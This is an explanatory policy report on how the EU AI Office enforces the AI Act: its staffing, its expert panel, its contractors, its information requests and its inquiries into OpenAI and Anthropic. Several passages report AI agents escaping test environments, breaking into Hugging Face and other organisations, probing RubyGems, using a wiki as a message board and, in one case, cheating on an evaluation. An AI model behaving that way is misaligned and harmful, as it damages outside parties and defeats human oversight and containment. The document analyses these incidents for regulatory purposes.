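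To test whether the lab's model can help attackers break into computer systems, the AI Office first needs a risk model, which describes who might attack, which steps they find difficult and how much help would be dangerous. Specialists then turn those steps into tasks for the lab's model. At least some of the tasks should stay secret, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill.

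The testers also have to get the model's best performance. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed once it has software tools, better instructions and several attempts, so a weak setup can make a dangerous model look safe. For some risks, testers need an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. That requires recruiting participants, and for biological or chemical risks the tasks must be realistic without being dangerous.

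The European Commission's list of profiles for its technology posts includes specialists in machine learning, security, model evaluation, computing infrastructure and specific risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

The computing power the Commission needs depends on how it accesses the model. If the testers use the lab's API, the lab runs the model and the Commission needs machines only for the test environment. If the Commission takes a copy of the weights, as its implementing regulation allows, it needs enough specialised chips to run the model and a facility secure enough to protect the weights, which are among the lab's most valuable assets.

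Security also has to keep the model inside the test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on an evaluation. A regulator that tests models for hacking ability runs the same kind of risk.

### The Scientific Panel and the Lead Scientific Adviser

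The Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Other members include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn.

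At least 80% of the scientific panel's members must come from the EU or the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), with no more than three from any one country, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can therefore include some of the British, American and Canadian specialists whom the AI Office can't hire as contract staff.

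With all 60 seats filled, a qualified alert needs the support of at least 31 members. Only 20 members, a third of the panel, need to authorise a request that the Commission demand information from a provider. The lower threshold makes sense because the panel may need the information to decide whether an alert is justified. A member acting as rapporteur submits the request and must show that the information is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office can refuse.

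The panel also helps develop evaluation methods, and its members can carry out Article 92 evaluations themselves. Most of the 60 members have full-time jobs elsewhere, and the panel pays rapporteurs and contributors only for specific tasks, so they add less capacity than 60 extra staff would. The panel first met in person on 23 November, at its second regular meeting (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), after a special meeting in October on loss of control and related issues.

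Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, holds the AI Office's most senior scientific post. As Lead Scientific Adviser, he supports the assessment of general-purpose models and the Office's work on testing and evaluation, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Before the Commission filled the post, the think tank CFG argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that talent was the "number one bottleneck" and that the EU institutions were very unlikely to have a suitable scientist already. Abate's appointment from outside addresses part of that criticism, although one adviser can't make up for a shortage of testers.

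The Commission's list of panel members, last updated in November, also includes Abate. If the list is current, the Office's adviser sits on the independent body that is supposed to alert the Office to risks. This makes the panel and the Office less clearly separate, though one member of 60 can hardly control the panel.

### Contractors

The AI Office has also bought in help. The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks:

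- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that arise from how AI and society interact.

For each risk, the contractor holds workshops with the Office to produce risk models and thresholds, builds evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also briefs the Office on new developments and carries out red-teaming (adversarial testing) and uplift studies on demand. The sixth lot covers software, cloud infrastructure support and methods for testing AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks.

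The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's budget at €9.08 million when the Commission announced it. By July 2025 the estimate had risen to €9.33 million, according to a copy of the notice on a Romanian tender site (licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €1.8 million for CBRN risks, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control, which leaves about €3.5 million of the earlier figure for the other three lots.

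FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN work with SecureBio and SaferAI. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists three subcontractors and a three-year term. On the announced budget, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year. That could pay for a small team and some well-chosen tests, but probably not for large uplift studies on every new model. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

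The consultancy Technopolis leads the sociotechnical lot, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. Work began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

The same specialists often serve several customers. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). SaferAI is a paid contractor of the AI Office and also helped organise a public letter urging the Commission to use its new powers. Labs are obvious customers for these skills too, so the independence rules for outside experts could exclude some of the most experienced testers.

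The Commission awarded these contracts before it adopted the implementing regulation. Contractors can build tests and advise the Office in the meantime, but the Commission would presumably have to appoint them under that regulation before they could test a lab's model under Article 92.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The obvious comparison is with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes three years of testing and research in partnership with industry. The AI Office dates from 2024, and most of its early work on general-purpose models went into rules, guidelines and codes.

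The British institute works with developers on standards and best practice, and wrote in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for them. It therefore relies on labs to cooperate. The AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a lab that refuses, but it has much less experience evaluating models.

The UK institute also hires outside testers. On 1 July 2025, after receiving 18 bids, it concluded a contract with a partner to research and evaluate cyber and autonomous capabilities (Find a Tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*). The Commission's use of contractors is therefore not in itself a sign of weakness. It matters more whether its own staff know enough to set the tests and challenge the results.

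### Access to Mythos before August 2026

In spring 2026, the Commission found it difficult to get access to a model by asking for it. In April, the American lab Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had hacking capabilities that posed a global cybersecurity threat. Anthropic gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies to let them fix flaws in their software before a wider release, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

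Anthropic had signed the GPAI Code, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier argued that the Code obliged the company to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as Mobile World Live reported in *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). But Anthropic's duty to assess its own model did not give the Commission a right to test it.

Commission officials also planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access. A Bloomberg story, published in the Miami Herald as *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said any decision would probably need US government approval. The August powers don't remove that obstacle, because the Commission can't overrule the US government, and a fine would be politically awkward if the provider was following its own government's instructions.

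By 11 May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos, while OpenAI was offering access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, without being asked (Sharecast News, 2026). The previous week, Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said that after August the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

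Anthropic offered at the end of May, about six weeks after the first reported talks, to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early access (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The offer went to ENISA rather than the AI Office, although Virkkunen told Parliament that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the Office.

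Even after Anthropic offered access, ENISA could not use the model immediately. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said that the EU still had to set up a framework for secure access. Anthropic's reluctance explains the first weeks of delay, but the EU was not fully ready either.

No Article 92 evaluation was publicly known by 6 December 2026, four months after the Commission gained the power to compel access, though it could have started one in confidence. In October, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testing one requires no order against the provider.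 The tests also suggest that the EU has some testing capacity outside the AI Office.

### Is the AI Office too small?

The first argument against the Office is that it has too few people. Even if all 38 people in the safety unit only tested models, there would be fewer than eight for each of the five risks in the tender. They also have to read providers' documents, follow new releases, manage contractors and answer alerts. Labs release new models every few months, so a thorough evaluation can be out of date before the Commission has finished debating it.

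*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports two criticisms from autumn 2026. The New York Times found, from more than 20 interviews, that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the necessary technical know-how. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. If Voss is right about the methods, hiring 40 more people will solve only part of the problem.

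The Act requires providers to test their models at their own expense and show the results, so the AI Office doesn't have to test every model itself. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers that sign the GPAI Code also commit to giving the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Office can then check the providers' documents for gaps and run its own tests only where they are needed. Touzet, who regards the Office's resources as limited, recommends concentrating them on the few providers with the most capable models.

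How far this helps depends on the suspected breach. To establish that the lab left a known weakness out of the documents it gave the bank, a lawyer and an engineer would probably only need to compare those documents with the lab's internal test results. Logs and release plans might show that the lab cut its cybersecurity tests short. But if the lab completed its tests but they were too easy, its records could show no problem. The Office would then need to run its own tests and have people skilled enough to defend the results against the lab's engineers.

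Documents can also leave out the judgements behind a result. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that labs decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make document review more useful and cost far less than a second testing programme.

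The AI Office can probably review the main providers' documents and, with contractors, run a few serious evaluations. It is too small to check each important release independently, and it would struggle to handle several urgent cases at once. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, which would make access easier and reduce the need to copy weights, but those teams would need the same kind of specialists the AI Office is still trying to hire.

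## The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions, many of them about copyright and training data. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they keep those models safe and secure.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the exact date. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has probably seen some of the letters. The date fits an early press report, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which said on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Articles that give 29 August or 1 September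 probably rely on later announcements. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, and the Commission discussed them publicly on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

### Questions about safety

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them so that people or an AI can't steal a model. For example, an AI agent working on the lab's computers could copy the model's weights to a machine outside the lab. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

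A provider can easily answer such questions without revealing much. The lab from the earlier example could truthfully write that it works with outside evaluators, even if those evaluators had three days with a filtered version of the model just before release. A useful answer would include how many days the evaluators had, which version they tested, what they recommended and which recommendations the lab rejected.

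Article 55 explicitly requires cybersecurity and protection of the model's physical infrastructure, but it doesn't say that evaluators must come from outside the company. It requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art, which depends partly on what other labs do. Asking several labs the same questions therefore helps the Commission judge each of them. If most labs give outside testers a month with the unfiltered model, a lab that gives them three days will find it hard to argue that its methods meet that standard.

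The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents probably influenced the questions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said in a speech on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. But the August requests seem to have been mainly a general check. The Commission later sent the two companies detailed questions about the incidents, in requests that the Scientific Panel contributed to.

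### One round of requests or two?

The accounts differ on whether the Commission sent the safety and copyright questions together and to the same companies. Euractiv describes separate requests, with safety questions for some developers of the most advanced models and copyright questions for more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who described a single group of more than 30 companies and listed safety, security and training together. According to a 9 October Reuters interview with Virkkunen, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies first about safety and then about copyright.

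The Commission most likely sent one round of requests with two sets of questions. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests that all recipients got a common set and these providers got a longer one. The spokesman may have added the two groups together. The order of events in the Reuters interview is doubtful because Euractiv had already reported the copyright requests on 26 August, although the Commission may have sent more of them later.

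It is unclear whether every developer that received the safety questions also received the copyright questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had approached companies about copyright if they had not published the form on their training data or had not answered its informal enquiries. A company that had published the form and answered the enquiries may therefore not have received the copyright questions.

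The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that they include Chinese companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Constantin cites a Euronews report from October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, and the Commission confirmed in November that it had questioned both about their incidents. Neither the report nor the confirmation shows that the two companies received letters in August.

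A provider's absence from any list of recipients would not mean much. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety request to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Those providers may have already answered the questions.

### From dialogue to formal requests

During a technical compliance dialogue, a provider can change its practices without a formal finding against it. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the dialogues serve both to assess compliance and to clarify providers' questions. In October, for example, Virkkunen said that regulators were advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time the assessments need.

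Mätzler, who saw this supervision from the providers' side, says it was "very cooperative" up to August. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative where they need one, and either signed the GPAI Code or found another way to comply. His firm sells help with some of this, but the list follows closely from the Act.

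The letters were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase probably comes from EU competition law, where the Commission can send a company a simple request or adopt a decision that orders it to answer. The Commission can fine the company for a misleading answer in both cases, but can fine it for not answering only after a decision. Euractiv describes a similar process for these letters, in which the Commission would send a second request to a company that ignored the first and could fine it if it still did not answer. Article 101 does not include this second step, so a provider would be unwise to count on getting a second request.

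The Reuters interview also gives the maximum fine as 7% of worldwide turnover, but that ceiling applies to prohibited AI practices, not to breaches by model providers.

### What a useful answer on copyright would contain

The summary of training content is the part of the documentation that outsiders can check. It is meant to let authors and other rights holders find out whether a developer may have used their work. Euractiv reports that many developers have published only sketchy information or none, and Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes several major developers' disclosures as vague.

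The Commission published its template for the summary in July 2025. It has three parts: general information about the model and the size and type of its training data, a list of data sources, and a description of how the provider processed the data, including how it respected opt-outs. The provider does not have to list individual works, but it must name the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content it collected from them. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

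The table shows how the lab in the example might answer badly and well.

| Topic | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | "We use publicly available data" | The names of the large datasets, with links |
| Web crawling | "We collect text from the open web" | The crawler's name, the months in which it ran and the main domains |
| Licensed data | "We work with partners" | Whether the lab has licences from rights holders, and for which types of content |
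| Customers' data | "We may use data to improve our services" | Which of the lab's services supplied data, and of what type |
| AI-generated data | "We use some synthetic data" | Which models produced it |
| Opt-outs | "We respect the choices of rights holders" | Which opt-out signals the crawler obeys, since when, and what happened to pages it had already collected |

The last row covers somewhat more than the template does. A website can opt out with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should not visit, but the lab may have copied those pages a year before the file appeared. The public summary might not show when the pages were copied. The Commission can formally request that information, along with crawler logs that show whether the lab followed its policy.

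Even a complete summary would only partly help the novelist from the earlier example, who suspects that a lab ignored an opt-out. If the lab took thousands of books from one large site, the summary should list that site. The novelist's own website, with a few sample chapters, is probably too small to appear. Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office should not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance, so the novelist would still have to go to court to establish an infringement.

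Some recipients may have had a good reason for not publishing a summary. A company whose only model was released before August 2025 is still in the transition period and could reply by giving the release date.

### Better answers or later sanctions?

By 9 October, about six and a half weeks after the letters went out, Virkkunen had told Reuters that she was assessing the responses, so at least some companies had replied. Neither the deadline nor the answers are public. By 6 December the Commission had not announced a fine or formal proceedings as a result of the requests. Its known follow-up was to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information.

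Starting with dialogue makes sense for several reasons. Engineers who talk to the AI Office informally can describe a problem they haven't solved yet. Once an incorrect answer can cost the company 3% of its turnover, lawyers will check every sentence, which makes the answer more reliable but probably narrower. Dialogue also suits an office with about 70 people in its two main enforcement units, and it lets the Commission learn what normal practice is before it accuses anyone of falling short. Before August, dialogue was the Commission's only option under the Act. It worked better with OpenAI than with Anthropic.

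In an open letter to EU leaders, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, a weakness that more questions alone can't fix. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a provider used or how its model did in evaluations. A model trained with just under 10^25 floating-point operations isn't presumed to pose systemic risk, so a provider near that threshold has a reason to undercount.

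Delay does the Commission little legal harm, since it has five years to impose a fine, but it may harm others more. Labs replace their models every few months, and a fine in 2029 for poor security in 2026 would not undo a theft. Providers also learn from how the first cases go. Before enforcement began, Christoph argued that the Commission's early choices, such as the order in which it uses its powers and how it treats signatories of the GPAI Code, would shape how seriously providers and other governments take the EU's approach (reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*).

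The case for patience is much stronger for safety than for copyright. Nobody has settled how much access an outside evaluator needs or how well a lab must guard its weights against its own agents, and the Commission can learn a lot by asking. By contrast, it can check whether a company has published a summary by looking at the company's website. The duty had applied to new models for a year when the letters went out, and by Virkkunen's account the recipients had either not published the summary or not answered the Commission's informal questions. If a company with a model released after August 2025 still has no summary and no good explanation, the Commission has little to learn from further dialogue and should open proceedings.

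### Pressure from Washington

The companies with the most to lose from enforcement are mostly American. Virkkunen told Reuters that the most capable models come from the United States and China, so the extra questions for models with systemic risk concern companies from those two countries more than European ones. The Commission also sent requests to companies in Europe and Asia, which made it harder to accuse it of singling out American firms.

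The US government opposes international AI regulation because it says this would hold back innovation, and President Donald Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Uuk reports that Virkkunen acknowledged the American opposition in autumn 2026 but said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules. The US objections in that account are to an international agreement on AI safety, and are not evidence that Washington tried to stop the Commission's August requests to American labs.

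Some evidence suggests that politics affects how far the EU is willing to go. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage if other countries did not follow. Fines and market restrictions would be much more likely than questionnaires to provoke a dispute with Washington, which may partly explain the Commission's caution, along with its small staff and stated preference for dialogue.

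The US midterm elections in November may have eased the pressure a little. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that a weakened Trump would make agreement more likely. Uuk reports that von der Leyen saw Congress as a possible partner on the subject but expected the work to take time.

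## The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, though it was reportedly preparing to. Any case would probably depend on whether the AI Act covers tests that a lab runs before it releases a model, and whether the Commission can fine a lab for conduct from before August 2026.

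### The incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation, as Arnold and Llerena describe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

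Two more incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

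### Which incidents a lab has to report

The reporting duty in Article 55 covers only "serious incidents". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, under which an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
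- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hacking is not on the list, though a break-in at a company that hosts AI models could count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights rules if personal data leaked. Neither is certain. Signatories of the GPAI Code, however, commit to sending a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Most leading Western labs except Meta signed the Code, according to Euronews (2026).

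OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* on 18 September. Cornelißen writes that the Commission told Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had also filed a report on the wiki incident, but Euractiv says OpenAI did not. Euractiv is probably right, because its account is later and its reporter had questioned the Commission about OpenAI's reports. The 7 September confirmation may have concerned the Hugging Face report instead.

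Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly. The Act leaves some room for that reading, because an incident is serious only if it leads to harm. Agents that leave messages on a wiki have hardly caused serious harm to property, and even a real attempt to exploit a flaw in RubyGems might not count if it failed. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. (Herbosch is a member of the Act's Scientific Panel.) A regulator would learn a lot from near misses, so not requiring reports of them looks like a gap in the Act.

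Labs have little legal reason to avoid reporting doubtful cases, though a report could still damage their reputation. When the Commission published its template for serious incident reports, it made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### From voluntary documents to formal requests

The Commission first relied on contact with the two companies and on documents they provided voluntarily. On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesperson Regnier about OpenAI's agents. Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

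Regnier declined to say when OpenAI's incident report arrived, which matters because the duty is to report without undue delay. The Commission also would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Which versions were available could decide whether the Act applies, as explained below.

The EU had other sources of information by then. By 10 September, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such tests can show how well a model hacks, but not how carefully a lab contained an earlier model in July. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

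Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports an interview from the same day in which Virkkunen said that the AI Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models". If that is right, the Act also covers the period before a model's release.

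On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news that the EU was investigating the two companies. The AI Office had judged their voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the report. The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November and said that the Scientific Panel had contributed questions after its special meeting. It had asked the companies about:

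- all instances in which their models breached containment;
- whether the incidents affected the EU;
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

The Commission has not published the date of the requests. If the panel's questions were in the letters that Euronews described, the AI Office must have sent them between 9 and 14 October. Alternatively, it may have sent the questions later, in a second round.

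Virkkunen also gave a speech in Dublin on 14 October, in which she described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. She was most likely talking about the August requests to the wider industry, which covered the same topics, and Constantin notes that she did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. Some reports, including Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), present the speech as the announcement of the inquiries.

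### No formal proceedings yet

Some headlines went further and said that the Commission had opened formal proceedings in October. The German IT company ctsd makes this claim in *EU ermittelt* (2026) and also confuses the July breach with a separate security incident at Hugging Face in June 2024. Some of the confusion may have come from the word "investigating" in more careful reports. The word fairly describes sending questions, but the Commission opens formal proceedings only when it is considering a fine.

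Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to take that step. Its sources said proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' answers. Both statements can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. Stanciuc reports that neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

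Bloomberg's sources also suggested a possible legal basis, which is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covers risk assessment at that stage.

### Does the Act cover a test before release?

The labs can rely on two exclusions in Article 2. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the EU market, or on a system before it is put into service there.

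Article 2(6) probably won't help either company. It would protect a university that trains a model only for an experiment, but a company that sells its models would struggle to show that science was its sole purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) treats the exceptions for scientific research and for product-oriented research separately. A cybersecurity test of a future product is product-oriented research, so the relevant exclusion is Article 2(8).

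Its wording favours the labs, because it explicitly mentions testing and has no exception for dangerous models. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A lab could therefore argue that an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, and so can't be one with systemic risk.

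The Commission would answer with Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether these come from a model's "development", its release or its use. It could argue that the Act would not mention development separately if the duty began only at release. Other parts of the Act also address the period before release. The duty to notify the Commission can begin during training, and a recital calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release.

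The safety chapter of the GPAI Code supports the Commission's reading. Its signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The chapter also requires signatories to assess the risks of offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control. The Commission says in its general FAQ that the rules for models also apply to AI agents, and that providers must consider a model's autonomous capabilities in their risk management.

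But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can't use it to widen the Act. The Commission can fine a signatory for breaching Article 55, but not for breaking a promise in the Code that goes beyond that article. The Code also can't bring a test under the Act if Article 2(8) excludes it.

Article 55(1)(b) can also be read more narrowly without making the word "development" redundant. On this reading, a provider must address risks that come from development, but only once the model is on the market. For example, the provider may keep training the model after release, or a flaw from early training may cause harm years later. This reading fits Article 2(8) better than the Commission's because it doesn't require ignoring a clear exclusion.

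Because the incidents reached real companies, the Commission might point to the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check conformity. A model that unexpectedly escapes a test environment does not fit that definition well, since the lab never meant to test it on real companies.

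Article 55 requires labs to test their models adversarially, and a lab could also argue that fines for accidents during these tests would encourage labs to make them easier. This is a good reason to judge a test's containment separately from its difficulty, but it doesn't justify exempting containment from the rules. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses must follow safety rules even though their research is useful.

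### How the answer depends on the model

Article 2(8) applies only to activities before release, so whether it covers a lab's testing depends largely on which model the lab was testing and whether that model was already on sale in the EU.

| Model under test | Does Article 2(8) exclude the test? | Who has the better argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | No | The Commission |
| Unreleased update of a model on sale in the EU | Probably not, if both come from the same pre-training run | The Commission, narrowly |
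| New model that the lab later releases in the EU | Yes, at the time of the test | The lab on the test itself; the Commission on the risk assessment at release |
| New model that the lab uses only for research and tests | Yes | The lab |
| New model that the lab also uses for its daily work | Unclear | The lab, if the work takes place outside the EU |
| Model on sale only outside the EU | Probably | The lab |

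The second row is based on the Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update built on that run would therefore be a new version of a model already on the market. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court might disagree if the update were far more capable than the original.

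Once a new model is released, the Commission may be able to consider some of what happened before the release. Suppose the lab from the earlier examples tests a new model in March, the model breaks into a hospital's systems, and the lab releases it in June. The Commission may be unable to treat the March test as a breach, but it can ask whether the lab took the incident into account when it assessed the model's risks for the June release, and fine the lab if it ignored the incident.

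A lab that never releases its most capable model might avoid even that. Under one of the Act's recitals, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even when their provider uses them only internally. But recitals only help to interpret an article and can't override it. Also, putting a system into service for a company's own use counts under the Act only if the use is in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work in the United States.

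The Hugging Face case falls under two rows of the table, because the agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena describe only the second as unreleased, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If it was on sale in the EU, OpenAI can't rely on Article 2(8) for it, and the Commission could build its case on that model alone. OpenAI might reply that the unreleased model did most of the damage. The Commission would then need logs of what each model did.

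Anthropic's position is harder to judge because Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny, described Anthropic's model only as recent. If the model had not been released anywhere when the tests took place, Anthropic has a stronger defence than OpenAI.

### If the victims were outside the EU

The Act binds any provider that places models on the EU market, and Article 55 does not require a victim, so a lab cannot defend itself just by showing that all the victims were American. A lab breaches its duty to assess risks when its assessment is inadequate, even if nothing goes wrong.

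The location still matters for two reasons. First, Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", which the Act defines partly by their significant impact on the EU market, so the Commission would have to show that the weakness could have led to serious harm in Europe. That shouldn't be difficult for a model that breaks into companies over the internet, because it could attack a European company as easily as an American one. Second, the actual harm affects how grave an infringement is, and therefore the fine.

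This probably explains why the Commission asked the companies whether the incidents affected the EU. Many European developers use Hugging Face, so a breach there could have affected them. The Graz wiki is a clearer link to the EU, though the harm seems to have been small.

### Proving a failed risk assessment

Even if the Act applies, the Commission can't infer a breach from the hack alone, because a careful lab can suffer an accident it could not reasonably have predicted. The Commission would need to compare the lab's precautions with the state of the art at the time. To impose a fine, it must also show intent or negligence.

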